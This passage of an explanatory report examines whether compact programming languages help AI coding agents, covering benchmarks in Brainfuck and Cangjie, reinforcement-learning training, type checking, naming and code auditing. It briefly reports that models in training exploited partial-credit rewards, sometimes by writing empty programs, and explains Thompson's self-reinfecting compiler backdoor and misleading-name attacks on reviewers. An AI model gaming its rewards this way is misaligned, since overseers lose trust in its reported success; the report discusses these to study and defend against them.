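| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

GPT-5.4 went from solving none of the Whitespace problems to solving all of them. The rules may have been a little more forgiving, because according to the agents' instructions, the interpreter ignores visible characters. But its scores rose just as sharply in the other languages. The table also shows differences between models that perform similarly on ordinary work. All six score between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, the collection of real Python bugs.

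The two strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate their Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code, a technique called metaprogramming, though their instructions didn't suggest it. On one early Brainfuck problem, Opus first wrote 1,884 bytes by hand and failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python generator, whose 24,500-byte output passed all six. In Python, the agent can name each memory cell and write the routine for printing numbers only once, instead of keeping track of every `>` and `<`.

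Sharma and colleagues then required the agents to write the target language directly. In Brainfuck, the number of problems solved fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Opus. Scores in Befunge-98 also dropped sharply. The researchers enforced the rule by removing the agents' command line, so part of the drop may have come from being unable to use it for other things. The agents didn't need Python to write generators. With generators in JavaScript, GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems and Opus 63, and with generators in Rust they solved 79 and 55.

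This experiment weakens the case that missing data explains the original scores. An agent has to understand Brainfuck to write a generator that produces correct Brainfuck, and GPT-5.4 did this for nearly every problem. So its failures when writing Brainfuck directly probably came more from the bookkeeping than from ignorance of the language.

An agent that writes a Python generator to produce code in another language spends its tokens on Python, so making that language more compact wouldn't save it much. Wu and colleagues saw a milder version of this in agents that tried out ideas in Python before writing OCaml or Rust.

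The weaker agents mostly lacked the code to carry out the strategy. Sharma and colleagues first gave them written advice, based largely on what Opus had done: write a generator, build reusable parts and test them. In a second version they added a small library of such parts, for jobs like arithmetic and printing numbers, but no solutions. These are the Brainfuck problems solved out of 80:

| Agent's model | No help | Written advice | Advice and library |
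|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Advice alone had almost no effect. This suggests that a few working tools for a new language could help models more than a longer primer, which is consistent with Tacit, where extra explanation stopped helping after a certain point. But the model must be capable enough to use the tools, and Haiku was not.

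A stronger model can also need fewer tokens in an unfamiliar language. Opus solved the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half the tokens Sonnet used, because it found a reusable method earlier. More test runs per problem helped Opus, but Haiku stayed near the bottom.

### A real language with little public code

Because no company needs Brainfuck programs, Cangjie is a better guide to what would happen with a serious new language. It is a statically typed, general-purpose language that came out in 2024 for writing apps for HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system. There is still little public code in it.

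Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?*, translated 248 tasks from Python by hand to make a benchmark called CangjieBench. Of these, 164 ask for a single function and 84 for a whole class, which is a group of functions that share data. The researchers compared several kinds of help. One was a 2,146-token summary of Cangjie's grammar. Another was retrieval, in which software searches a collection for text that seems relevant and adds it to the prompt. The table shows the share of tasks solved from a written description, and the tokens read and written per task by one of the models:

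| Help | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2 | Qwen3-Coder | Tokens per task (Qwen3-Coder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 15.3% | 2.8% | about 1,000 |
| Grammar summary | 50.4% | 40.7% | 33.9% | about 3,300 |
| Retrieved documentation | 26.2% | 23.8% | 14.1% | 1,700 to 4,600 |
| Retrieved code | 33.9% | 23.0% | 16.5% | 1,700 to 4,600 |
| Coding agent | 66.9% | 31.9% | 21.4% | about 36,000 |

With no help, 84% of failures came from models using other languages' syntax. For example, they wrote `if x > 0:` as in Python, but Cangjie needs parentheses around the condition. With the grammar summary, the share fell to 30%. After that, the most common problem was calling library functions that don't exist.

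Retrieval did worse than the summary, despite drawing on the official manual and more than 60,000 pieces of code. One task required taking part of a string, but the search returned documentation about lists. The model then guessed that Cangjie had a `substring` function, which it doesn't. A keyword search works badly when the task description and the relevant page share few words.

GPT-5 was the only model that did better with an agent than with the grammar summary. With Qwen3-Coder, the agent in the table used about 11 times as many tokens as the summary and solved fewer tasks. A different agent program used about 221,000 tokens per task and solved only 19% of tasks.

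Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-5 generate ten separate solutions with the grammar summary in the prompt. The averages below combine their results for functions and classes, and the cost given for one attempt is a tenth of the cost of ten.

| Method (GPT-5) | Tasks solved | Tokens per task | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar summary, one attempt | 50% | 5,900 | 12,000 |
| Grammar summary, best of ten | 78% | 59,000 | 75,000 |
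| Coding agent | 67% | 468,000 | 700,000 |

Token use rises much faster than accuracy. Compared with a single attempt, the agent solves about 41 more of the 248 tasks and uses roughly 2.8 million more tokens for each additional task solved. The apparent efficiency of making ten attempts depends on counting a task as solved if any of the ten programs passes the tests. Without tests as good as the benchmark's, nobody would know which program to keep.

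The difference in price is probably smaller than the difference in tokens. Qwen3-Coder's agents wrote less than 3% of the tokens they used and read the rest, mostly documentation and earlier turns, which providers often discount. But the agents used all these tokens because they didn't know the language well, and even a very concise language would be unlikely to save that many.

Familiarity with Python can also cause mistakes. Cheng and colleagues gave models the correct Python solution and asked for the same program in Cangjie. With the grammar summary, GPT-5's score on the single-function tasks fell from 64.0% to 44.5%, because it copied Python constructions that Cangjie doesn't allow. The agent could correct these after seeing the compiler's errors, and its overall score rose from 66.9% to 77.0%. This suggests that making a new language look like a popular one, as Tov does with TypeScript,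 could introduce mistakes, at least when the model can't run the compiler.

### Can training remove the handicap?

The studies described so far used existing models without training them further. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues instead trained small models to write Lua, Julia, R, OCaml and Fortran, which all have far less public code than Python. Their method, Agnostics, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

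Each language normally needs its own exercises and tests. Agnostics avoids this by testing only what a program does when it runs. For example, a typical Python exercise is to write a function that recognizes non-prime numbers, and the test checks that `is_not_prime(10)` returns `True`. In the Agnostics version, the program reads the number 10 as text and has to print "True", so the same test works in any language. To add a language, a researcher writes a short configuration file that specifies how to install and run it, sometimes with a few tips for the model.

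During training, the model writes 32 programs for each problem. A program gets a reward *R* of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. Its *advantage* compares that with the rest of the group:

advantage = (*R* − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 2 of the 32 programs pass. The average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so each successful program has an advantage of about 3.9 and each failed one about −0.26. Training makes the tokens in the successful programs more likely and those in the failed ones slightly less likely, and it limits how much one update can change. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues considered giving partial credit, for instance for code that runs but gives a wrong answer, but rejected it because models tended to exploit it, sometimes by writing empty programs.

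If all 32 programs fail, the model can't learn from them because none did better than the others. It therefore has to succeed occasionally before training can help. In Fortran, the starting model solved a training problem in only 0.09% of attempts, but that was enough for training to help. Over the whole of training, the success rate was 6.6%.

These are the percentages of LiveCodeBench problems solved in one attempt, before and after training on about 5,400 contest problems:

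| Language | Qwen 3 (4 billion parameters) | Qwen 3 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Lua | 11 → 23 | 11 → 25 |
| Julia | 10 → 22 | 9 → 25 |
| R | 10 → 15 | 9 → 19 |
| OCaml | 1 → 7 | 0 → 7 |
| Fortran | 0 → 15 | 0 → 17 |

Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, scored 6% in both OCaml and Fortran on the same test. The training didn't lower the models' scores in other languages. In a sample of the smaller model's OCaml programs, the share with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%.

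The tips were in the prompt only during training, so the trained model works without them. Training this way could eventually remove the need to send a primer on a new language with every request.

Training on a stronger model's solutions worked much less well. The researchers spent $96 on Fortran solutions from Claude Sonnet 4 and trained the 4-billion-parameter model on them, but it never scored above 3%. Sonnet 4 wasn't very good at Fortran either, so its solutions were poor training data.

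The trained models still fail at least three-quarters of these problems, two even smaller models didn't improve at all, and nobody has shown that the method works for large ones. The results also may not carry over to a newly invented language, because all five languages existed long before the models did. Even Fortran makes up 0.07% of The Stack v2, which would contain no code in a new language.

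### Who would generate the missing code?

On the pessimistic view, a new language will always be behind. In *AI Convenience Loops Are Reshaping Language Choice*, robbyb910 relays an argument from Andrea Griffiths of GitHub that when AI tools work well in a language, more programmers use it, which produces more training data and improves the tools further. TypeScript's use on GitHub grew by 66% in a year, and by August 2025 it was the site's most used language. The growth alone doesn't prove that AI tools caused it, but a language with no users would have trouble starting such a loop.

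A converter can produce training data for a re-encoding such as SimPy directly from existing code, so the argument is wrong to assume that people have to write it.

A language with its own rules needs a different approach. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues describe an earlier project, MultiPL-T, in which a model translated Python functions into a rarer language and kept only the translations that passed tests. The model produced at least one working translation for about 30% of the functions within 50 to 100 attempts. However, someone has to write a small compiler to translate the tests into each language, and Python's types have to correspond to types in that language.

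Testing makes synthetic code useful for training. In earlier experiments that Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues cite, models trained on unchecked synthetic code for rare languages performed poorly. Training models more often on the existing human-written code brought only small gains.

General progress may also reduce the handicap without special training. In tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of its OCaml problems. It worked as an agent with a compiler, under much easier conditions than those in which Claude Sonnet 4 scored 6%, but that is how people would normally use a new language.

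On balance, the evidence suggests that models' handicap in unfamiliar languages lasts only until somebody generates and tests enough code. Somebody would have to pay for that work. Most customers of a proprietary model can't retrain it as they like, so its developer would have to be willing to train it on the language. Huawei has a reason to want models that write Cangjie, because its app developers need them. There is less reason to pay for training in a language whose main selling point is brevity, because the finished program is usually a small part of what an agent writes.

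## Which features other than brevity help a model write correct code?

An agent that makes fewer mistakes can use fewer tokens even if its programs are longer. Some language designers therefore think a language for models should be explicit and quick to check. Researchers have measured how type checking and variable names affect models, but support for most of the other features still comes from the experience of the people who propose them.

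### The case for longer code

Ronacher used to think the huge amount of existing code would keep current languages in place, but he now expects many new ones. A new language has few libraries, but an agent can port a missing one from another language. He had an agent build an Ethernet driver in JavaScript this way, because that was easier than connecting his program to an existing driver. He also points out that many languages gave up some clarity for brevity because their designers assumed typing was laborious. Now that models do the typing, he might accept longer code if it left less ambiguity for a reviewer.

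Valim puts token efficiency near the bottom of a language designer's priorities because models are getting cheaper and context windows larger. He has used agents to write languages as different as HTML, Rust and Lean, and syntax seemed to matter much less for the agents than for him. He would rather languages offered stronger guarantees through types, runtime checks and automated tests.

Burns, Elbaum and colleagues (2026) blame syntax much more. In *Beyond Code*, a workshop report for the Computing Community Consortium, a US body that helps plan computing research, they argue that languages designed for people force models into wasteful trial and error, and they want new high-level languages for agents. They give no measurements for the claim about trial and error, and the evidence on compiler errors partly contradicts it.

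### Type checking

A type checker can catch mismatched types and calls to functions that don't exist. In *How a New DSL May Survive in the Era of LLMs*, Cotton (2026) values type checkers because they catch a model's hallucinations before the code runs.

This TypeScript code, simplified from an example in Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, contains a mistake made by Gemma 2:

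```
numbers.reduce((acc, curr) => {
    acc.push(curr);
    return acc;
}, []);
```

The code adds each number in a list to a new list, `acc`, which starts empty. From the empty list, the compiler infers a type for `acc` that allows no elements, so it rejects the line that adds a number. Writing `acc: number[]` in the first line fixes this.

The annotation adds about three tokens. Without it, an agent might read a 30-token error message, write 100 tokens of reasoning and rewrite 60 tokens of code, for a total of 190. With those illustrative figures, the annotation saves tokens if:

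chance that it prevents a failure > 3 / 190 ≈ 1.6%

That is about one use in 63. However, the original code also runs correctly as JavaScript, which has no type checker, so the annotation only prevents a failure that TypeScript's rules cause.

Types are more valuable when they expose a real mistake. In another of Mündler and colleagues' examples, a model wrote a function to find a number's largest divisor by trying each smaller number. The function returned nothing if the loop found no divisor, such as when the input is 1. In JavaScript, this could cause an error much later in a different part of the program. In TypeScript, the two-token annotation `: number` on the result makes the compiler reject the function. To compile, the function must return a number in every case, but the compiler can't check whether it's the right one.

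The same limit applies when a type describes the answer to a question. In an example from *LACUNA* (2026), a program asks a model for information about Alan Turing and requires a name, a birth year and a field of work. The model can't leave out the year or give it as text, but a wrong year would pass the type check.

Type checking can also cost more than it saves. In Endoh's experiment, adding a type checker raised the average cost by half in Python and more than doubled it in Ruby, though the tests were too weak to show much benefit from catching mistakes. On Luu's larger tasks, neither statically nor dynamically typed languages were better overall.

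### Blocking type errors while the model writes

A type checker normally reports a type error only after the model has written the code. Mündler and colleagues built a system called type-constrained decoding that prevents the model from writing type errors.

At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The new system adds a check after each pick. If *s* is the program so far and *t* is the new token, it accepts *t* only if:

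there is some text *s′* for which *s* + *t* + *s′* is a correctly typed program

Otherwise it sets the probability of *t* to zero and picks again, without rerunning the model. An ordinary compiler can't do this check because it works only on complete programs.

For example, a model had written `parseInt(num`, but `parseInt` expects text and `num` is a number. Without the system, CodeLlama continued with `, 10)`, which doesn't compile. The system blocked that and searched for operations that turn a number into text. It found `.toString()`, which CodeLlama used to complete the line correctly.

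Mündler and colleagues tested six models on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and of MBPP, a similar set of short exercises. These are the HumanEval results for five of them when they wrote programs from a description:

| Model | Compiler errors | Compiler errors with type constraints | Problems solved | Problems solved with type constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | 103 | 44 | 29.1% | 30.2% |
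| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 45 | 13 | 56.6% | 58.3% |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion) | 15 | 2 | 69.5% | 71.2% |
| CodeLlama (34 billion) | 86 | 28 | 41.0% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | 17 | 2 | 79.6% | 81.8% |

Across all six models, compiler errors fell by an average of 75% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. Accuracy improved much less, because a program can have the right types and still do the wrong thing. In programs written by stronger models, the type error was more often the only problem. Of the 21 Qwen programs that compiled only with the system's help, 15 also passed their tests.

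The system helped more with repairs, where a model receives a broken program and the compiler's message. The larger of the two small Gemma models repaired 34.9% of the HumanEval programs correctly, up from 24.0%.

The checks increased the typical time per problem by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP, though Mündler and colleagues hadn't optimized their software for speed. Some programs still failed. In one case, when the system stopped CodeLlama from calling `.sort` on a number, the model switched to `.toString` and kept adding calls without ever finishing the line.

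Companies that run proprietary models could add this method, but most of their customers can't, because they receive only the chosen tokens and not the full set of probabilities. Current models probably make fewer type errors in TypeScript than the models tested did, so the method may be most useful for languages that models know less well. Mündler and colleagues cite an evaluation in which 40% to 60% of models' programs in OCaml and Haskell didn't compile. They suggest that designers of new languages could write compilers that check unfinished programs from the start.

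Their results also give little support to the claim that syntax designed for people causes trial and error. On average, only 6% of the compiler errors were syntax errors and the other 94% were type errors, so different brackets or keywords would have prevented very few failures. But these results are for TypeScript, which is a popular language. In Cangjie, models without help failed mostly because they used other languages' syntax. A new language for agents would have the same problem until models learned it.

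### Declared side effects

Like Tacit, Ronacher's sample language tracks side effects. Each function lists the outside resources it needs:

`fn issue(sub: UserId, scopes: []Scope) -> Token needs { time, rng }`

This function creates a login credential, here called a `Token`, that expires after 24 hours. It needs the current time and a random number generator, `rng`. An agent writing a test can see from the label that it must supply both, and can set the clock to a fixed time. Without the label, the agent might use the real clock and write a test that passes only on some runs.

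Every function that calls `issue` needs the label too. Ronacher has experimented with a code formatter that adds these labels automatically. That saves work but weakens the protection. If a function that should only do arithmetic starts using a database, the formatter will label it and all its callers, and nothing will fail, so a reviewer has to notice the new labels.

The language in *ETAS* (2026) is stricter, because its compiler can check the order of effects as well as which ones a function has. In one example, an agent proposes a change to some code, and the compiler can enforce a rule that another agent must get a person's approval before it asks to write the file. *ETAS* reports tests in which these checks worked, but it didn't measure whether models write better programs because of them. Vera also makes programmers declare effects, and models did fairly well in it, but it has so many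 other unusual features that we can't credit the result to this one.

### One way to write each thing

Python has several ways to insert a number into text. `"{} items".format(5)` and `"%d items" % 5` both work, but mixing them as `"{} items" % 5` causes an error. If Python allowed only one form, a model would have no other form to confuse it with.

The language that Claude described to AkitaOnRails would also give each operator only one meaning. In Python, `+` adds numbers but also joins text, so `"5" + "5"` gives `"55"` without an error. If the language had a separate operator for joining text, this mistake would cause an error immediately. However, allowing only one form makes code longer, as in Tacit.

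A *domain-specific language* (DSL) also reduces a model's choices, because it includes only what one kind of task needs. *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* (2026) recommends using DSLs to set clear limits on what a model generates. Its example is Tickloom, a small language for illustrating how distributed computer systems behave.

A model still has to learn the small language. InfoQ's *Your Next DSL Author Is a Language Model* describes an approach called Typed Domain Grounding, which puts the small language inside an existing typed one. The model then writes mostly familiar code, and the existing compiler finds mistakes for it to fix. kUML does this for software design diagrams. For example, this line of Kotlin connects two boxes in a diagram:

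`association(source = order, target = orderItem)`

If the model misspells `orderItem`, Kotlin's compiler reports an unknown name. But in `attribute(name = "id", type = "UUID")`, the type is quoted text, so the compiler alone wouldn't catch a misspelling there. An embedded language gets the full benefit of type checking only if its designer uses quoted text sparingly.

kUML's developers report that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 100% on a ten-task benchmark of how often models produce valid diagrams. The same small model solved only 47% of the tasks in Tacit, though those tasks were very different. Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, since a model that succeeded 75% of the time would still get all ten right in about 6% of tests. The developers don't compare the result with PlantUML, an older diagram language that they say models know well from training, so it's unclear how much the type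 checking helped.

### Meaning that is visible in the text

Many programmers use a *language server*, a program that supplies their editor with information about the code, such as the type of a variable. This lets them leave the type out of the code. Ronacher finds that agents often don't start a language server, and the server may not work on an incomplete example from documentation. Without it, an agent that reads `let x = load(id)` has to open another file to find out what `x` is. With `let x: Invoice = load(id)`, the agent can read the type on the same line.

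Valim makes a similar argument for writing out the types of a function's inputs and results. Compilers can check more kinds of types than they can infer, so a language that requires written types can express more precise rules, such as that sorting a list must not change its length.

Ronacher also wants names that are easy to find with a plain text search. In Go, programmers usually write `context.Context` instead of `Context`, so an agent can see where the name comes from. The prefix adds about two tokens. At the Claude Fable 5.2 prices given earlier, reading a 2,000-token file costs as much as writing 200 of these prefixes, so the prefix is worth adding if it saves an agent from opening one such file for every 200 times it writes the name. That seems plausible for names that many files share, but Ronacher gives no figures on how often this happens.

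### Do models need meaningful names?

The meaning of a variable name doesn't affect how a program runs, so a compact language can replace `quantity` with `q`. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tested whether names help models by replacing them with placeholders such as `class1` and `var1`. GPT-4o recognized a Minesweeper program that had its original names, but when they were replaced, it described the changes to the grid line by line and never identified the game.

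In a larger test, GPT-4o's score for summarizing classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100 without the names. DeepSeek V3 lost the least of the four models, falling from 87.7 to 76.7. Summaries of contest programs hardly got worse, probably because most of their names were already only a letter or two long and the programs' purpose was clear from the algorithm.

Models also became worse at predicting a program's output, even though the names don't affect it. Their accuracy fell from 85.7% to 76.1% for classes and from 85.4% to 71.2% for contest programs. Le and colleagues think the original names help models recall similar code from training. If so, part of the drop comes from the code looking unfamiliar, and training on a compact notation might reduce it.

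Removing meaningful names can help with some tasks. In *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026), models had to identify algorithms in code. Replacing the names with random ones reduced the share of algorithms they found by 4 to 5 percentage points, but a larger share of their identifications were correct. This may be because names such as `sort` for a method that does something else no longer misled them.

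Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, tested the effect of misleading names by replacing the names in programs with names from unrelated programs. The outputs of older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, often shifted toward what the borrowed names suggested. Different prompts and further training didn't eliminate the problem. Names had less effect when models had to infer a type that was clear from the surrounding code.

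Names can mislead a newer model too. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructed deliberately obscured code and kept names that were plausible but wrong.

Most of these experiments test how well models understand existing code, but names also matter when a model has to change it. In Hrubec and Cito's bug-fixing test, models fixed fewer bugs when names were shorter. Models still wrote working programs in Vera, which has no variable names, but they were writing new programs from descriptions that already explained the purpose, so they needed names less.

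### Clear block boundaries

Ronacher finds that agents often ignore indentation when they edit code and leave a formatter to fix it later. In Python, this can change what a program does without causing an error:

```
for x in items:
    total += x
count += 1
```

If the last line should have been inside the loop, `count` goes up by only 1, however many items there are. No formatter can detect this mistake. In a language with braces, the closing brace marks the end of the loop, so a formatter can restore any lost indentation.

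Braces and brackets also cause trouble. A tokenizer may split a run such as `))))` in unexpected places, and Ronacher finds that models easily miscount the closing brackets in Lisp, although a missing bracket at least causes an error.

The measured evidence that braces help is weak. In most of Wu and colleagues' comparisons, agents used fewer tokens in Python than in Java or Rust, which both use braces. Indentation therefore can't be a major handicap for models that have seen so much Python.

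### Useful error messages and tests

A check helps only if the agent can understand the result. In *AI agents know the popular DSLs. Here's how to teach them yours*, Steyert-Woods (2026) describes how a model using the configuration language of CircleCI, a service that automatically builds and tests software, could misspell a setting and learn of the mistake only minutes later. He let Claude see the compiler's response after every edit. Claude then replaced a system of several thousand lines with a plain configuration file, which worked on its first run. This is one success without a comparison. He also had to make sure the feedback was correct, because a wrong message could lead an agent to "fix" code that already worked.

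Ronacher wants a single command that either succeeds or fails. A TypeScript program that fails its type check can often still run, which gives an agent conflicting signals about whether the code works.

Even accurate error messages may not be enough for a weak model to fix its code. When Mündler and colleagues gave the smallest Gemma 2 model HumanEval programs that didn't compile, along with the error messages, it got only 33.5% of them to compile. Blocking type errors as it wrote raised that to 56.4%. The Gemma model in Wu and colleagues' experiment kept returning to the same OCaml type errors. A message that suggests a specific correction might help more than one that only reports a mismatch, but neither experiment compared the two.

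Tests can catch mistakes that types can't, such as a wrong formula. NanoLang requires them, and Ronacher's sample language has a built-in way to write them. But an agent that misunderstands a task can make the same mistake in the test as in the code. If the divisor function returns 1 for an input of 1, and the agent's test expects 1, the test will pass even if the task called for a divisor smaller than the input.

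## Could people still read and audit such code?

Someone who knew what the task required could spot the mistake in that divisor function by reading it. If the code is in a compact language, they can read it directly, read an automatic conversion into a familiar language, or ask a model to explain it. An *audit*, in which people check what code does and whether it's safe, can use any of these methods, but each requires trusting something different.

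### Reading the compact code directly

Reading the compact code directly requires the least trust, because the reader relies only on their own understanding of it and on the compiler following the language's rules. But the code is hard to read. For example, ilo puts operators first, so someone reading `>=*+a b c 100` has three unfinished operations to keep track of by the time they reach `a`.

Short names can also slow readers down. In *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend* (2017), Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt asked 72 professional C# developers to find defects in 15-line functions. The identifiers were full words such as `request`, abbreviations such as `rqs`, or single letters. Developers found the defects 19% faster on average with full words. They weren't significantly faster with abbreviations than with single letters, so shortening `request` to `rqs` may lose most of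 the benefit of a descriptive name.

The paper illustrates this with a faulty login check. With single letters, its last line is:

`return u == u1 and p == u1`

With words, it becomes:

`return username == user and password == user`

This code compares the password with the stored username, so anyone who knows a username can log in by entering it as the password too. The first version has the same bug, but a reader has to look up `p` and `u1` to see it.

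The experiment measured how long developers took to find a defect but not how often they missed one, because Hofmeister and colleagues excluded anyone who needed more than three attempts. The developers also knew that each function contained a defect. A reviewer at work doesn't know that and might approve the code before finding one.

*Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* reports a similar result for 88 Java developers, who found defects about 14% faster with longer, more descriptive names. The advantage disappeared when they looked for syntax errors. That makes sense, because a developer can spot a missing bracket without knowing what the variables mean, and a compiler would find it anyway.

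Other experiments found less benefit from long names. In *Meaningful Identifier Names*, Beniamini, Gingichashvili and colleagues gave people the same functions with different variable names and found no significant difference in how well they could modify the code. In a survey, people also strongly associated certain letters with certain types and meanings. For example, programmers commonly use `i` as a loop counter, so a compact language could keep that convention without making code much harder to read.

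In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson asked nine professional developers to work out what six Java methods from widely used libraries did. The methods had either their original variable names or consecutive letters of the alphabet in their place. The original names helped significantly with three methods. The names in the other three were poor or misleading, and they conclude that misleading names are worse than single letters. Most of the developers found the names of a method's inputs more useful than the names of variables inside it, so a designer who wants to shorten names could start with the variables inside a function.

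All these programmers knew the languages they were working in. A language with unfamiliar symbols as well as short names would probably slow them down more.

Short names also save very little. They removed 2.9% of the tokens in Hrubec and Cito's test. In a 10,000-token program, that would save 290 tokens, or about 1.2 cents at the Claude Fable 5.2 prices given earlier. A reviewer on $60 an hour earns that in less than a second. If anyone is going to read the program directly, short names almost certainly cost more than they save.

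Leaving out types can also make code harder to review. Ronacher finds it frustrating when a proposed change contains complex operations but doesn't show their types.

### Reading a converted version

A converter avoids most of these difficulties. With DualCode, for example, the model writes SimPy and the person sees normal Python. The person then has to trust the converter, and how much that matters depends on which version the computer runs.

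Suppose a compact program subtracts a payment where it should add it, and a faulty converter shows the subtraction as an addition in the Python that a reviewer reads. If the computer runs that Python, the fault does no harm here, because the computer adds the payment as the reviewer expects. If the computer instead runs a directly compiled copy of the compact version, it subtracts the payment even though the reviewer approved an addition, and reading the Python more carefully won't reveal the problem.

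Converting a program to Python and back doesn't rule this out either. A converter that swaps addition and subtraction in both directions returns every program unchanged, even when the Python in between is wrong. Running the original and the Python version on the same inputs would expose the swap if the tests cover the affected code.

It is safest to run the same text that the reviewer read. SimPy suits this well because its programs become ordinary Python before they run.

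#### Why a compiler can hide a flaw

Even if the reviewer reads exactly the text that goes into the compiler, the compiler itself could add something. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explains how. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a flaw in Unix's login program that would let him log in as any user. It took three steps:

1. He changed the C compiler so that, whenever it compiled the login program, it made the program accept an extra password that he knew. The login program's source code stayed clean, but anyone who read the compiler's source would see the change.
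2. He added a second change. Whenever the compiler compiled a new version of itself, it inserted both changes into the result.
3. He compiled this source once and then deleted both changes from it. The compiled compiler still contained them, and added them to every later version that it built from the clean source.

After the third step, nobody could find the flaw by reading source code, because it existed only in the compiled files.

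A compiler can pass on something that isn't in its source. Thompson gives a harmless example. C programmers write `\v` for the vertical tab character. The first person to add `\v` to the compiler has to write the character's number, 11. Once they have compiled that version, they can replace the 11 in the source with `\v`, because the compiled version already converts `\v` to 11. The number is no longer in the source, but each new compiler still gets it from the compiler that built it.

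Thompson concludes that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". wiert.me's *Ken Thompson* (2016) notes that compilers have been infected in practice, in Delphi in 2009 and in Xcode, Apple's software for building apps, in 2015.

*Diverse double-compiling* can detect a hidden change like Thompson's in a compiler that was built from its own source. An auditor compiles that source with a second, unrelated compiler. This produces a new copy of the suspect compiler, which should behave the same way, though its bytes differ. The auditor then uses the new copy to compile the source again. If the source is complete and compilation always gives the same output for the same input, the result should match the suspect compiler byte for byte. A hidden change would cause a mismatch, unless the second compiler contained it too.

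The check requires a second compiler for the language, and a new language usually has only one. A model could write another much more cheaply than a team of people could. Preferably, this would be a different model from the one that wrote the first compiler, since two compilers by the same model might share mistakes.

Tacit has a simpler problem, which is that its compiler may never have had a human reviewer. On the blog Hauntemplations, Tacit's author calls the compiler "100% vibe-coded", which means accepting a model's code without examining it closely. The author relied on tests and on two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to get it right. Someone who reviewed a Tacit program line by line would still be relying on that compiler. Thompson's trick of a compiler that reinfects itself doesn't apply directly, because Tacit's compiler is written in Rust, although the author may later rewrite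 it in Tacit.

Cutlet is another case like Tacit. Sethi's *I built a programming language using Claude Code* describes how Claude wrote every line of the language in four weeks. Sethi read none of the code and built automatic safeguards instead. That is reasonable for a hobby project, but a bank that wanted to use Cutlet would have to audit the compiler before it could trust an audit of any program written in it.

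#### When the names are in another file

A readable view can be wrong even when the converter works perfectly. Tacit, for example, keeps names and comments in a second file, separate from the program's logic.

Suppose a program lets administrators delete customer records. It calls a function that is supposed to check whether the user is an administrator, but really checks only whether they have logged in. In the readable view, the line might be:

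`if is-admin user then delete-record id else 0`

The line looks safe because of the name `is-admin`, which comes from the second file. Most reviewers would have noticed the problem if the function had been named `is-logged-in`. Somebody could change one name to the other without altering the logic, and a reviewer who looked only at changes to the logic would miss it.

A Python function can also have a misleading name, but the name is in the same text as the logic, so a tool that lists changes will show both. Tacit's second file includes a fingerprint that identifies the code it belongs to. The fingerprint can reveal that the names are attached to the wrong version of the logic, but it can't show whether a name is accurate. Reviewers would need to treat a change to the names as seriously as a change to the code. Avidan and Feitelson's results suggest that reviewers who doubt the names might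 do better to hide them for a while.

### Asking a model to explain it

Huntley argues that people can rely on explanations instead of reading code. As an example, he presents a short, deliberately obscure Haskell function whose names are nearly all single letters, and suggests asking a model to explain it as if to a child, with Python as a reference. The model answers that the function sorts the letters of a word alphabetically by reversing the word, then repeatedly swapping neighbouring letters until nothing moves. Its Python version has helpful names and comments.

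This is an improvement for someone who doesn't know Haskell, and the summary is correct. But the Python version contains a misleading name. One of its functions goes through the word once, swaps letters that are out of order, and returns a true-or-false value and the new word. The code stores the first value in a variable called `moved`, and according to the comment it reports whether anything moved, but it's true when nothing moved. Given "ba", the function swaps the letters and returns `False` and "ab".

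The program still works because the code that uses this value treats it as "done". But if somebody trusted the comment and changed the code to continue while `moved` was true, a word that needed sorting would get only one pass, and a word already in order would make the program repeat itself until it crashed.

The explanation also doesn't mention that reversing the word has no effect on the result, since the letters end up in alphabetical order anyway. An auditor would want to know this, because a step with no purpose in a real program might be a leftover or a sign of a mistake elsewhere.

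The Python is also not an exact substitute for the Haskell. Its functions call themselves once for each letter, and Python normally stops a program after about a thousand nested calls. The Haskell version could sort a text of 2,000 letters, but the Python version would crash. Someone who tested only the Python could misjudge the Haskell program that actually runs.

So a person who relies on a model's explanation has to trust that it is accurate and includes everything important. Models, like people, can be misled by names, as the experiments with borrowed and poisoned names showed. If the same model writes and explains the code, the explanation may repeat the original misunderstanding. Asking a different model should help, though two models can make the same mistake.

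A better safeguard is to test predictions drawn from the explanation. A reviewer could ask what the function should return for "ba", then run it. If the comment about `moved` were right, the function would return `True`. It doesn't, so the test would expose the error in seconds. This method works for any claim about what a program does with a particular input. It works less well for a claim such as "this program never sends data to anyone else", which no small set of inputs can confirm.

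#### What a shared text is for

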